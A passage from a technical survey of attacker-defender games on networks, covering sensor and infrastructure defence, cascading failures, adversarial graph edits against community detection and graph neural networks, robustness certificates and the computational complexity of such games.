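max over f of [ min over a of J(f, a) ].

The damage J comes from the controllability Gramian, a matrix that describes how strongly a signal entering at one node can move the rest of the network within a fixed time. Its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries, has a direct interpretation. Disturb node f by one unit, let the agents average, square every agent's displacement at each moment, and add the squares up over all agents and over the whole period. In symbols,

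J(f, a) = ∫ from 0 to T of ‖x(t)‖² dt,

where x(t) lists the displacements at time t, starting from 1 at node f and 0 elsewhere.

Suppose three sensors form a line and the period is 10 units of time. Disturbing an end sensor causes damage of 3.61, and disturbing the middle one causes 3.44, so a myopic attacker would choose an end. The defender can add only one link, between the two ends. This turns the line into a triangle, in which the damage is 3.44 wherever the attacker strikes, so an attacker who anticipates the response has no reason to prefer an end.

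The defender cannot prevent most of this damage. Averaging preserves the total, so a disturbance of 1 permanently displaces each of the three sensors by 1/3, which contributes 3.33 to the damage. In a network of n sensors, this contribution is T/n, and adding links cannot reduce it.

### An attacker who follows a rule

Mailhot and colleagues then extend the game to many stages. In each stage, the defender sees the captured node and chooses a link. The attacker then moves to the node within two steps of the current one where the damage would be greatest given the new link, except that with probability 0.1 it picks a node at random from the whole network. The defender minimises the total expected damage, with each stage counting 3% less than the one before.

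The solution is not an equilibrium, because only the defender optimises. The attacker is greedy and never accepts a smaller gain now to reach a better target later. The attacker's random moves are best responses only if the node happens to be among the best available. An attacker who could make the same moves but planned ahead could always imitate this behaviour, so the calculated damage is a lower limit on what such an attacker could achieve against this defender. Mailhot and colleagues leave that attacker to future work.

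The order of moves also differs from the single round. In each stage, the attacker sees the defender's new link and then moves, and the damage occurs at the node it moves to. The link therefore has to protect against the next attack. The node the defender observed matters mainly because it limits where the attacker is likely to go.

When the attacker follows a fixed rule, dynamic programming can solve the defender's problem exactly by computing the value of each situation from the values of those that may follow. Mailhot and colleagues compared this solution with a learning method that estimates the same values from sampled attacks and measured responses. They also tested a defender who added links at random.

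| Defender's policy | Total damage, 20 nodes | Total damage, 100 nodes |
|---|---|---|
| No added link | 54.4 | 12.9 |
| Random link | 50.9 | 12.8 |
| Exact solution | 33.7 | 10.6 |
| Learned solution | 33.8 | 10.8 |

The learned solution came within 0.23% of the exact one on 20 nodes and within 1.76% on 100. A random link hardly helps, so most of the benefit comes from choosing the right one. One extra link reduces the damage by about 18% in the larger network, compared with 38% in the smaller one.

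Learning was slower than an efficient version of the exact method, taking 43 seconds compared with about 4. In an earlier comparison on 100 nodes, learning took about a minute and the exact method took nearly two hours, but that version of the exact method repeated many calculations. Learning could still be useful when the defender has no model of the network, but in the 100-node test the learner measured almost every possible combination of node and link, so the test doesn't show that learning can work with few measurements.

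The last test simulated 20 sensors tracking an airborne intruder. The spread between their estimates of its position averaged 20.6 km without an attack and 160 km with one. Adding links reduced it to 120 km with the exact solution (25.2% less) and 122 km with the learned one (24.0% less). The defence removed less than a third of the spread that the attack had caused. The attacker visited the same fixed sequence of nodes in every case, so the test doesn't measure how well the added links work against an attacker who adapts.

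### Building before the attack

The defender in these games starts with a given network. *A Dynamic Game Approach to Strategic Design of Secure and Resilient Infrastructure* (Chen, Touati and Zhu, 2019) adds an earlier stage in which the defender builds the network. The attacker then cuts links, and after some time the defender can repair the damage. The defender's payoff is the fraction of time the network is connected, minus a cost for each link built or repaired. The attacker's payoff is the fraction of time it is disconnected, minus a cost for each link cut.

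In one example, ten drones relay communications after a disaster. Each link costs the defender 0.05, and each cut costs the attacker 0.125. The attack comes at time 0.3, and repair takes another 0.2. The connected network with the fewest links is a tree, which has nine links and no spare routes. If the defender builds a tree, the attacker cuts one link, gains 0.2 from the time the network is disconnected, and has a payoff of 0.075 after the cost of the cut. The defender loses 0.2 for the same period, plus the cost of nine links and one repair, and has a payoff of 0.3.

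If the defender instead builds a ring of ten links, the attacker has to cut two to disconnect it. That costs 0.25 and gains only 0.2, so the attacker doesn't attack, and the defender ends up with 0.5. The defender pays for ten links in both cases, but building the tenth before the attack instead of after it prevents the attack. The paper's text calls the network in this example a tree, but its formula gives the ring.

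The best network depends on how long a repair takes. The values below come from Chen and colleagues' formulas, using the same costs and time of attack.

| Time until repair | Links built at the start | Attack | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.125 | 9 (a tree) | None | 0.55 |
| 0.125 to 0.25 | 10 (a ring) | None | 0.5 |
| 0.25 to 0.375 | 15 (three per drone) | None | 0.25 |
| 0.375 to 0.5 | 9 (a tree) | One cut, then repaired | From 0.125 down to 0 |
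| Above 0.5 | None | None | 0 |

Quick repair alone deters the attacker, because cutting a link then costs the attacker more than it gains. As repair gets slower, the defender needs more spare links to deter an attack. Eventually the spare links cost more than they save, so the defender does better to build a tree and accept one cut. If repair is even slower, the network isn't worth building.

An attacker can also deter the repair. Suppose five nodes form a tree, repairing a link costs the defender 0.1, and cutting one costs the attacker 0.05. The attack comes at 0.6 and the defender can repair at 0.85, with 0.15 of the period left. If one link is cut, repairing it is worth 0.15 to the defender and costs 0.1, so the defender repairs it. If two are cut, repairing both is still worth 0.15 but costs 0.2, so the defender leaves the network down. A single cut therefore keeps the network down for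 0.25 and gives the attacker a net payoff of 0.2, while two cuts keep it down until the end and give 0.3. In general, if the defender is willing to repair at most k links, the attacker cuts k + 1, as long as the gain from the longer outage exceeds the cost of the extra cuts. The jammer who blocked all five links used the same strategy.

The time of the attack matters for the same reason. After an early attack, the defender has enough time to benefit from a repair, but waiting leaves the attacker less time to benefit from the outage. In another example, a cut costs 0.05 and the defender can pay for faster repair. If the attack comes before time 0.515, the defender restores the link 0.37 after the cut, so the attacker earns 0.32. From 0.515 onwards, repair isn't worthwhile and the outage lasts to the end. The attacker therefore strikes at 0.515 and earns 0.435. This assumes that the defender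 knows in advance when the attack will come. Chen and colleagues suggest using expected values when the defender knows only the probabilities, but the attack may then damage the network in ways the defender didn't plan for.

### Cascading failures

In all these games, a link that nobody attacks keeps working. In a power grid, however, the load from a failed line moves to other lines and may overload them, setting off more failures in what is called a cascading failure. *Sequential Attacker–Defender Game on Complex Networks Considering the Cascading Failure Process* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2021) presents a Stackelberg game of several rounds based on this process. Both sides choose which features of the network to target or protect, and how much of their resources to commit. Huang and colleagues look for good strategies with an iterative search, which can handle large sets of options but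 doesn't by itself prove that a strategy is optimal.

In earlier models of repeated conflict, the players followed given strategies instead of optimising. *An Experimental Evaluation of Robustness of Networks*, by Kim and Anderson, describes a model by Nagaraja and Anderson in which an attacker and a defender take turns removing and rebuilding parts of a network. Kim and Anderson added a cost for each operation. In other work on cascades, the defender moves first, as in the game that Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) propose for interdependent infrastructure networks.

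The speed of the response matters more when failures can cascade. Suppose two power lines each carry 5 units to a city and can carry at most 8, and a third line carries 3 units to a town that has no other supply. If an attacker cuts one of the city's lines and the operator does nothing, the other line is overloaded with 10 units and fails too, so the city loses all 10. An operator who reacts in time can disconnect 2 units of demand and keep the second line running at 8. This limits the loss to 2, so an attacker who expects this response cuts the town's line instead and causes a loss of 3. If the second line would fail before the operator could react, the attacker does more damage by cutting one of the city's lines.

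## Editing a graph that a detection algorithm will read

Deleting a link from a graph that records who writes papers with whom, or who pays whom, can change a detection algorithm's output. Someone who wants to stay hidden can therefore edit the graph before the algorithm reads it, and the algorithm's owner can try to reverse the edits. These edits do no physical damage, unlike cutting a power line, which reduces what a grid can deliver.

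### Hiding from community detection

Community detection divides the nodes of a graph into groups with many links inside each group and few between groups. Analysts use it to find scientific disciplines in networks of coauthors and fraudulent organisations in networks of payments. Some people may want to escape it to protect their privacy, while a money launderer may want to avoid suspicion when another member of the same group is exposed.

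In *Attacking and Securing Community Detection*, published in December 2025, Yifan Niu, Aochuan Chen, Tingyang Xu and Jia Li model this conflict as a game called CD-GAME. The attacker acts on behalf of a set of target nodes and tries to keep the algorithm from putting them in the same community.

Users of a social network usually can't test their edits on the company's own algorithm, so the attacker needs a surrogate model that behaves similarly. The surrogate in CD-GAME looks for a division with a low normalised cut, which is the number of links leaving a community divided by the number of link ends at its nodes, averaged over all communities.

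Suppose a single link joins two triangles. If we split the graph at that link, each triangle has one outgoing link and seven link ends, so the normalised cut is 1/7, or about 0.14. If we instead split off a corner that isn't on the joining link, the ratios are 2/2 for the corner and 2/12 for the rest. Their average is about 0.58, so the first division is better.

The surrogate is a graph neural network that combines each node's features with those of nodes up to two links away, then uses the result to give the node a probability of belonging to each of K communities. Training lowers the normalised cut and penalises vague assignments and very unequal communities. It needs no examples of correct communities. The surrogate's weights then stay fixed while the players edit the graph.

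### How the players choose their edits

Each player has a list of candidate edits, one for each pair of nodes whose link the player may change. In the main experiments, a target can change only links in its immediate neighbourhood. Each candidate has a score between 0 and 1, and the set of scores is the player's edit mask. A player with a budget of two edits makes the two with the highest scores. An edit deletes the link if it exists and adds it if it doesn't. The scores can vary continuously, so the players can improve them with derivatives instead of searching every combination of edits.

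The attacker tries to scatter the targets by making this quantity as large as possible:

min over pairs of targets i, j of KL(C_i, C_j).

C_i is the surrogate's list of community probabilities for target i. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two lists are identical and grows as they become less alike. Only the most similar pair counts, so the attacker gains nothing by separating other pairs further.

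The defender sees the altered graph but not which links changed, so it can't simply reverse the edits. It relies instead on the tendency of linked people to be alike. If x_i is a number that describes node i, the defender tries to lower the Rayleigh quotient

R = [sum over linked pairs of (x_i − x_j)²] / [sum over nodes of x_i²].

Suppose two nodes have x = 1, two others have x = −1, and one link joins each matching pair. R is zero because linked nodes have the same value of x. If an attacker links a node with x = 1 to one with x = −1, the numerator becomes 2² = 4 and the denominator is also 4, so R rises to 1. Deleting the new link returns R to zero.

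In each round, the algorithm selects the highest-scoring edits for both players, applies the attacker's edits to the original graph, and then applies the defender's edits to the result. The surrogate divides the edited graph into communities, and the algorithm uses the outcome to update both masks. The defender's update treats the attack as fixed, while the attacker's update uses a total derivative of the kind derived earlier, which is meant to account for how the defence changes in response.

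### How much of the attack survives the defence

Niu and colleagues tested the game on six datasets. One is DBLP, a network of 5,304 authors with links between coauthors, and the others link papers, products or images. On DBLP, they divided the network into ten communities and chose ten targets from each, five with the most links and five picked at random. The budget equalled the number of targets unless they stated otherwise, and they averaged the results over five runs.

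They used two measures of how well the targets hide:

M1 = (communities that contain targets − 1) / [(K − 1) × the most targets in any one community],

M2 = the share of all other nodes that are in a community with at least one target.

Both are between 0 and 1, and higher values are better for the attacker. M1 stays low unless the targets are very spread out. With ten targets and ten communities, it is 0.037 if the targets occupy three communities with six in one of them, and 0.067 if they occupy four with five in one of them.

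| DBLP | M1 | M2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original graph | 3.61% | 34.11% |
| Attack with no defence | 6.06% | 44.89% |
| The same attack, then the defence | 3.58% | 35.67% |
| Attack that anticipates the defence | 4.54% | 41.02% |

The undefended attack scatters the targets somewhat, but by the M1 calculation above, about half of them probably still share a community. The defence removes all of the attacker's gain on M1 and most of it on M2. An attacker who anticipates the defence keeps 38% of the undefended gain on M1 and 64% on M2. The M1 figure is (4.54 − 3.61)/(6.06 − 3.61).

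The same calculation for all six datasets shows that DBLP is the least favourable to the attacker.

| Share of the undefended gain that survives the defence | M1, myopic attack | M1, anticipating attack | M2, myopic attack | M2, anticipating attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBLP | −1% | 38% | 14% | 64% |
| Cora | 12% | 58% | 20% | 68% |
| Photos | 9% | 65% | 12% | 88% |
| Citeseer | 10% | 48% | 31% | 74% |
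| Flickr | 9% | 59% | 41% | 78% |
| OGBN-Arxiv | 3% | 44% | 25% | 64% |

Anticipating the defence helps on every dataset and by both measures, but some of the differences are small. On Cora, the anticipating attack raises M1 by only 0.26 percentage points more than the myopic one, and the published averages do not show how much the five runs varied.

The edits also work on algorithms other than the surrogate. On DBLP, Niu and colleagues tested them against Louvain and Leiden, two standard methods that don't use neural networks. On M2, the anticipating attack kept 63% of the undefended gain against Louvain and 66% against Leiden, close to the 64% for the surrogate. On M1, it kept 44% against Louvain and 27% against Leiden.

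The attacker's reach also affects the results. When targets could change links up to three steps away instead of one, the undefended attack on DBLP raised M1 to 8.36% and M2 to 63.42%.

These tests may make the attack look stronger than it is, because the defender's mask changes alongside the attacker's and may still be short of a best response when the algorithm stops. A direct check, which the tests don't include, would hold the anticipating attack fixed, run the defence from the beginning with the same budget, and measure how much of the attack's effect remains.

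### One obvious edit or two quiet ones

A small example from DBLP shows how the edits differ. It has 12 nodes from two communities, machine learning and bioinformatics, and the target is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. An attacker who ignores the defence moves the target into the other community by deleting one link, to a very similar node. The defender restores that link, which returns the target to its original community.

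In the game, the attacker leaves that link alone and instead adds one link and deletes another, both between less similar nodes. Together, these edits move the target. The defender adds a different link, which doesn't undo the change. The attacker's two edits have a smaller direct effect for their cost, but the defender removes less of that effect.

The attacker makes two edits here instead of one, so part of the success may come from the larger budget, just as a second cut helped the attacker in the hub example. A fairer test would give the myopic attacker two edits as well. The example also needs a different objective from the published one, because the published objective compares pairs of targets and this example has only one target.

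### Checking the equilibrium

Niu and colleagues write in their abstract that the players reach a Nash equilibrium, but their formal definition is a Stackelberg equilibrium with pessimistic tie-breaking, which Fiez and colleagues also use. The word "Nash" is defensible if the defender's strategy specifies a response to every possible attack, because backward induction then gives a Nash equilibrium of the sequential game. But Niu and colleagues also describe the equilibrium as a point where neither player gains by changing a decision while the other's decision stays fixed, and a Stackelberg equilibrium needn't have that property. In the hub example, the attacker cuts C but would rather cut B if the spare for A stayed active regardless of the attack.

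The attacker's update has a more serious problem. As noted earlier, the printed total derivative uses the payoff's sensitivity to the attack where it should use the sensitivity to the defence, and the mistake recurs in the pseudocode. If the two masks have different lengths, the printed product can't be calculated.

With this error, the printed expression equals (1 + r′) · U_a in the notation used earlier, so unless r′ is −1, it is zero only where U_a is zero. That condition and the defender's own are the first-order conditions for a Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game. An algorithm that followed the printed formula exactly would therefore search for the outcome described in the abstract, not the one in the definition.

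### A defender whose loss is a straight line

The formula for r′ also requires the defender's loss to curve upwards at the best response, but the Rayleigh quotient doesn't curve when the node values x are fixed.

Let w be (x_i − x_j)² divided by the sum of all the x_i², and let m be the defender's mask value for the pair i, j. Deleting an existing link with weight m changes R by −wm, and adding a missing link with weight m changes it by +wm. These changes add up across pairs, so R is linear in the defender's edits. Every second derivative is therefore zero, and the matrix that the formula has to invert has no inverse.

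Niu and colleagues derive their formula by setting the derivative of the defender's loss to zero, but this condition also fails. For each pair of nodes, the derivative is the constant −w or +w, and it is zero only if the two nodes have identical values, in which case the defender is indifferent to the edit. Each mask value is the output of a sigmoid, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Differentiating with respect to the sigmoid's input adds some curvature, but for nodes with different values the slope still never reaches zero, so the input keeps moving in one direction.

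A linear loss also makes it hard to explain why the defender restores a deleted link. Adding a link can't lower R, because (x_i − x_j)² is never negative. Niu and colleagues' argument that a defender who minimises R will add links between similar nodes therefore holds only if the defender has to add a link. A defender free to choose would delete the links between the least similar nodes and add none, yet the defender in the 12-node example adds a link in both cases.

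The defence works well in the experiments, so the code probably does something the formulas leave out. It might recalculate the node values from the edited graph. Adding a link between two similar nodes could then make them more alike and lower R, and R would no longer be linear in the edits. The matrix of second derivatives might then be invertible, but Niu and colleagues would need to check both this and whether the loss curves upwards.

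If the node values are fixed, a small extra term can supply the missing curvature. Suppose the full edit would change R by c, and the defender minimises

cm + τ[m log m + (1 − m) log(1 − m)]

for each pair, where τ is a positive number. The best response is m = 1/(1 + e^(c/τ)), which always lies strictly between 0 and 1. The second derivative is τ/[m(1 − m)], which is always positive, so the inverse exists. A budget that limits the sum of the mask values would add one multiplier to the formula.

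The choice of τ involves a compromise. With τ = 0.1, a deletion that lowers R by 0.3 gets a mask value of 0.95, and one that lowers it by 0.05 gets 0.62. With τ = 0.01, both values are above 0.99. A small τ therefore keeps the defender's edits nearly whole, but the response then barely changes except near c = 0, so the derivative is little help to the attacker. A large τ makes the derivative useful, but only against a defender who makes partial edits, which no real defender can do. The extra term gives the defender no reason to restore deleted links, because every addition still gets a lower value than every useful deletion.

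### Existence is not convergence

Niu and colleagues prove that CD-GAME has a Stackelberg equilibrium, using the argument given earlier for all finite games. The proof is sound apart from a misprint. The proof doesn't use the algorithm, so it would be equally valid if the algorithm chose edits at random.

Guarantees for algorithms of this type are narrower. Fiez and colleagues prove that in a smooth zero-sum game, their Stackelberg updates can stably settle only at local Stackelberg equilibria. To converge, the updates must start close enough to one of them. When the follower also learns step by step, the leader has to learn more slowly so that the follower can stay close to a best response. In games that aren't zero-sum, the updates may settle at a point that is not an equilibrium.

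CD-GAME meets few of these conditions. The players have different objectives, the game uses only the highest-scoring edits, and nothing in the published method makes the attacker learn more slowly. Each update also uses only the sign of the derivative, so every score moves by the same amount. Anticipating the defence therefore changes an update only when the indirect effect opposes the direct effect and is larger. If the indirect effect cancels 90% of an edit's benefit, the attacker still raises that edit's score by as much as if it had ignored the defence.

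An exhaustive search could determine whether a better attack exists in the 12-node example. Twelve nodes form 66 pairs, which allow 2,212 attacks of at most two edits, including no edit. If the defender has the same options, there are about 4.9 million combinations of attack and response, few enough for a computer to check. If the search found a better attack, the tables above would still show that anticipation helps, but they would understate how much.

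### When the algorithm learns from the altered graph

The surrogate in CD-GAME finishes training before the edits begin, so this is an evasion attack, meaning an attack on a trained model. In a poisoning attack, the attacker edits the graph before the model trains on it. This is also a leader-follower game, but the follower is the training procedure, which finds the weights that best fit the altered graph. Like the pipeline operator in network interdiction, it takes no defensive action.

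*Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) introduced an influential method for this problem. The models under attack classify nodes, such as papers in a citation network, after training on the correct classes of 10% of them. The attacker wants to cause as many errors as possible on the rest. It doesn't know which model the defender will train, so it plans the attack against a simple surrogate model. It also doesn't know the correct classes of the remaining nodes, so it uses the surrogate's predictions instead.

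The method follows the training step by step, so it doesn't need the inverse matrix. Training takes many small steps, and each moves the weights in the direction that reduces the error. Because each step depends on the graph, applying the chain rule one step at a time gives the effect of a change in the graph on the final weights. The result is a meta-gradient, which estimates how each possible edit would affect the errors after training.

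The earlier jamming case, in which the defender's loss was a − ad + d², shows how the two approaches are related. The exact response has a slope of 1/2. Suppose the defender instead starts from a fixed d and repeatedly subtracts 0.1 times the derivative 2d − a. The slope s of d with respect to a starts at zero and becomes 0.8s + 0.1 after each step. It is 0.24 after three steps, 0.45 after ten, and approaches 1/2 from below. An attacker who follows too few steps will therefore underestimate how strongly the defender responds. Zügner and Günnemann similarly found that following only 10 training steps instead of 100 could make their attack much weaker.

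If the defender's loss is linear, as in CD-GAME with fixed node values, it grows by the same amount at every step, so the answer depends entirely on where the attacker stops.

Links are either present or absent, so Zügner and Günnemann use the meta-gradient only to rank the possible edits. They add or delete the link with the highest score, retrain the surrogate, recalculate the scores, and repeat until the budget runs out. They exclude edits that would isolate a node or visibly change the distribution of the number of links per node.

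They also tested a version that ignores how the graph affects the weights, and so counts only the direct effect. The table gives the share of nodes that a standard graph neural network misclassified after each attack changed 5% of the links.

| Dataset | Original graph | Direct effect only | Effect on training included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 16.6% | 17.2% | 24.5% |
| Citeseer | 28.5% | 28.3% | 34.6% |
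| PolBlogs | 6.4% | 7.8% | 22.5% |

The attack that ignores training has almost no effect on the first two graphs. Another of their experiments shows why. They trained one set of weights on the original Cora-ML graph and another on a version with a quarter of its links changed. The original weights classified 85% of nodes correctly on the original graph and 83% on the altered one. The weights from the altered graph classified only 52% correctly even on the original. With the weights fixed, the attack lowers accuracy by 2 points, so nearly all of the damage comes through the weights learned from the altered graph. On Citeseer, changing 5% of the links made the neural network less accurate than a model that ignores links altogether.

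### Defences that work until the attacker knows about them

About 71% of the attack's edits on Cora-ML added a link between nodes of different classes. Defences such as the Jaccard filter described earlier rely on patterns like this.

*Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, by Felix Mujkanovic and colleagues, re-tests published defences against an attacker who knows the defence. Before running any experiments, the team sorted 49 defences into categories and chose seven to attack. For each one they designed an adaptive attack, which takes the defence into account, and compared it with an attack planned against an undefended network.

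The adaptive attacks lowered measured robustness by 40% on average. The measure covers a range of budgets. For attacks on the whole graph, it counts only accuracy above that of a model that ignores links. Almost half of the defences did worse than the undefended model, and most of the others made little difference.

Breaking a defence took from minutes to days of work. The Jaccard filter took about half an hour to break, because the attacker can avoid links that the filter would remove. SVD-GCN, which replaces the graph with an approximation that keeps only its broad structure, took three days because its derivatives were too unstable to guide an attack. The team planned the attack on a simpler approximation with usable derivatives, then tested the edits on the real defence. Edits to 2% of the links reduced SVD-GCN's accuracy on Cora-ML to below 24%. An attack designed for one defence is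 a poor test of another, because different defences are vulnerable to different edits. The best edits against SVD-GCN added links to nodes that already had many, whereas deleting links was unusually effective against three other defences.

*Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (2024) introduced the first adaptive attacks of this kind on five graph transformers, newer models that let nodes exchange information beyond their direct links. Small changes to the links could cause catastrophic errors, in some cases worse than in older networks. Training the models on adaptive attacks was an effective defence.

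### What recent tests disagree about

Researchers in 2026 still disagree about how much knowledge to assume the attacker has. *Let Prompts Bridge Defense Knowledge* (2026), which describes a defence that cleans the graph, considers both an attacker who plans against a surrogate model and one who fully knows the defender's model. Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) ran more than 453,000 experiments for *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* but left out attacks built to defeat a particular defence. They argue that in practice neither side knows the other's model or strategy.

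The two approaches can lead to opposite conclusions about the same defence. GNNGuard, which reduces the influence of links between dissimilar nodes, was among the seven defences that Mujkanovic and colleagues found to be less robust than reported. But in tests by Ngo and colleagues, it was the best defence on networks where linked nodes tend to share a class. When the attacker could change one link per target on the Cora citation network, attacks succeeded on 13% to 32% of targets with an undefended model and 6% to 8% with GNNGuard. These results can both be right, because an attacker who doesn't know the response function may do little damage even if one who knows it does much more. The defender has to decide which attacker to prepare for.

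Ngo and colleagues tested one attack, PR-BCD, in a version that uses derivatives of the defended model. It did only marginally better than the version planned against a surrogate. This is only weak evidence that knowing the defence helps an attacker little, because Mujkanovic and colleagues found that applying a standard attack directly to a defence can give a poor adaptive attack. They had to replace unstable components and change the attack's objective before some of their attacks worked.

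The benchmark also found problems that affect every kind of test. Earlier studies mostly chose targets without regard to their number of links. Nodes with many links were hard to attack even without a defence, with error rates between 5% and 28%, so a sample with few of them makes attacks look stronger. A simple attack that picks links using only the nodes' features and number of links, with no optimisation, caused the most errors in 19 of 45 evasion tests against defended models. The more sophisticated attacks are therefore probably far from the best response to these defences.

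A perfect robustness score can also be misleading, because a model that ignores the graph is unaffected by edits to it but learns nothing from the links. On one network where linked nodes tend to differ, GNNGuard removed every link, and no attack changed any of its predictions. Mujkanovic and colleagues therefore compare defences with a model that uses no links.

*GPromptShield* (2026) explains that attackers can defeat a defence that relies on a single property, such as similarity, by respecting that property. It describes an alternative that trains a detector on links generated by attacks. However, the attacker can treat the detector as one more response function and look for links that it accepts.

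In *RGDM*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) leave the attacker's links in place and add artificial nodes and links that resemble clean data. On Citeseer, adding 785 links lowers the share of malicious links from 25% to 20.6%, but only because it increases the total number of links. They report modest but consistent gains over a strong existing defence, including in tests with adaptive attacks. They state that their theorem, which covers a simplified linear model, doesn't guarantee the robustness of the full system.

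By the same standard, the fairest test of the defence in CD-GAME is an attacker who anticipates it. On DBLP, the defence removes all of the myopic attack's gain on M1, but only 62% of the anticipating attack's gain. Niu and colleagues compared their defence with five others using only the myopic attack, so the ranking might change if the attacker adapted to each defence.

### Guarantees that cover every attack

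Even a strong adaptive attack gives only an upper bound on a defence's robustness, because a better attack may exist. A certificate gives a lower bound by proving that no attack within a given budget can change a prediction. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) obtains a certificate by dividing the links among many separate models.

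One defence uses a fixed rule to assign each possible link to one of k groups, based only on the features of the two nodes. The defender trains one model on each group, and the models vote on the class of every node. Adding or deleting a link affects one group and so changes at most one vote. Suppose that, for some node, 35 of 50 models vote for one class, 10 for a second and 5 for a third. Each changed vote can reduce the lead of 25 by at most 2, so no attack with 12 or fewer edits can change the result. This guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the whole defence, and the defender doesn't have to work out the best attack.

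With k groups, the guarantee can cover at most k/2 edits, so more groups allow a stronger guarantee. But each model then gets fewer links. On Cora-ML, when there are more than 50 groups, they contain almost no links, so the models learn little from the graph. Gosch and colleagues address this by having each model predict likely missing links from its own group and add them before training. A malicious link can then affect only its own group's predictions, so the guarantee still holds. They report stronger guarantees than earlier methods and competitive accuracy on unaltered graphs. The guarantee applies only to predictions made by this vote, so it can't show whether an existing defence such as GNNGuard is safe.

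## Finding the best attack by computation

Gradient methods can find a good attack on a detection algorithm, but they can't prove that no better attack exists. The simplest way to be sure is to enumerate every attack within the budget and solve the game by backward induction. In a network of 100 links, an attacker can choose three to cut in 161,700 ways. If each response takes a millisecond to compute, checking them all takes under three minutes. But there are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten links, and checking those would take about 550 years.

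Enumeration is therefore practical only for small budgets. Larger budgets require methods that rule out most attacks without examining them, and the choice of method depends largely on how hard the defender's response is to compute.

### NP and Σ2P

Complexity theorists classify problems by phrasing them as yes-or-no questions, such as "Can the attacker disconnect at least 50 nodes?" A question is in the class NP if every "yes" has evidence that a computer can check quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size. If the defender does nothing, the attack itself is the evidence, because a computer can remove the attacked links and count the disconnected nodes. NP-complete questions are the hardest in NP. A fast method for one would give a fast method for all of them, but none is known.

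When the defender responds, the question becomes whether some attack disconnects at least 50 nodes whatever the defender does. The attack is still the evidence, but checking it now requires finding the defender's best response. If that is quick, the question stays in NP. Otherwise it may be harder and belong only to a larger class, Σ2P (read "sigma two P"). Σ2P contains questions of the form "Is there a first move such that every second move leads to the required result?", where any single pair of moves is quick to check. The hardest of these questions are Σ2P-complete. No known method solves them quickly, even with a machine that immediately answers any NP question.

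### Placing controllers after or before an attack

Both classes appear in the controller game of Gutowski and colleagues, in which the attacker deletes nodes to cut other nodes off from the defender's k controllers.

If the attacker goes first, the defender can find the best response in time proportional to the size of the network. The deletions split the network into pieces, and one controller saves the whole piece that contains it, so a defender with k controllers puts one in each of the k largest pieces. With two controllers and pieces of 9, 6, 4 and 1 nodes, the defender saves 15 nodes.

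Choosing the attack is NP-complete even against a single controller. With one controller, the attacker wants to make the largest remaining piece as small as possible. Deciding whether a given number of deletions can leave every piece with at most about half of the remaining nodes is known to be hard.

If the defender goes first, the attacker has to find the best attack on controllers that are already in place. This problem is also NP-complete. The proof shows that a fast method for solving it would also find cliques, which are groups of nodes that are all linked to each other. Finding a clique of a given size is a standard NP-complete problem.

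Suppose we want to know whether a group contains three people who are all friends with each other. We build a new network with one node for each person and one for each friendship. We link all the people to each other, link each friendship to its two members, and put a controller on every person. The attacker may delete three nodes. Deleting a friendship's node removes only that node, but deleting both members of a friendship also cuts off the friendship's node. Three deletions can therefore delete or cut off at most six nodes in total, and the total is six only if the attacker deletes three mutual friends.

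For example, let Ann, Bob and Cat all be friends, and let Dan be friends only with Cat. Deleting Ann, Bob and Cat removes six nodes, the three people and the three friendships among them. Deleting Bob, Cat and Dan removes only five, because Bob and Dan aren't friends. For a clique of t people, the target is t + t(t − 1)/2.

Choosing the defender's first move is harder still, and this problem is Σ2P-complete. In that proof, each person also has a private extra node, which survives the person's deletion only if it holds a controller. The defender has to place controllers so that every clique of size t includes someone whose extra node holds one. Even checking a proposed placement means making sure that there is no clique of size t without such a person.

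The best attack on a known defence is easier to find on some networks. Gutowski and colleagues give a method for interval graphs, where nodes are intervals on a line and overlapping intervals are linked. Its running time grows at most as the fifth power of the number of nodes. Another method works on networks that resemble trees, and its running time triples with each added unit of treewidth, a measure of how far a graph is from being a tree. Because a computer can check a defence quickly on both kinds of network, choosing the defender's first move drops from Σ2P to NP. Gutowski and colleagues conjecture that this choice is easy as well. They don't give a corresponding method for an attacker who goes first.

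The defender's response is easy to compute only because the defender sees the attack first. If the defender knows just the probabilities of several attacks, choosing the best places for the controllers is NP-complete. Each attack may leave a different group of surviving nodes, and the defender has to choose a few nodes so that as many of these groups as possible contain at least one of them.

### When the response is hard too

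In the multilevel critical node problem, the defender vaccinates some nodes of a network, the attacker infects others, and the defender then protects more nodes to stop the infection from spreading along the links. In *Complexity of the Multilevel Critical Node Problem*, Nabli, Carvalho and Hosteins (2020) classify the computational complexity of each stage.

The attacker's problem is easy if the defender can't respond to the infection, all nodes count equally, and links work in both directions. The best attack is then to infect one node in each of the largest connected pieces of the graph. A myopic attacker, who ignores the defender's response, solves this same easy problem. If the defender can protect nodes after the infection and the attacker anticipates this, finding the best attack is NP-hard. Finding the defender's best response is also NP-hard.

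The next table compares several games. *On the completeness of several fortification-interdiction games in the Polynomial Hierarchy* (Boggio Tomasaz, Carvalho and colleagues, 2024) proves its results for the two three-move games that begin with protection or vaccination. Σ3P has one more alternation between the players than Σ2P.

| Order of moves | Last move | First move |
|---|---|---|
| Delete nodes, place controllers | Fast | NP-complete |
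| Place controllers, delete nodes | NP-complete | Σ2P-complete |
| Cut arcs, reroute flow | Fast | NP-complete |
| Protect arcs, cut arcs, reroute flow | Fast | Σ2P-complete |
| Infect nodes, protect others (unequal costs and values) | NP-complete | Σ2P-complete |
| Vaccinate, infect, protect | NP-complete | Σ3P-complete |

The first move can be easy to find even when a later move is hard. Nabli and colleagues give the example of a defender who can vaccinate every node. The best first move is then obvious, however hard the attacker's problem would otherwise be.

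These results describe the worst case as networks and budgets grow, so particular networks may still be quick to solve. But the results do limit the choice of method, because, as Kleinert and colleagues explain, a Σ2P-hard problem can't in general be rewritten as one ordinary optimisation problem of manageable size unless complexity classes that most researchers believe are different are equal.

### Replacing the operator's problem by its dual

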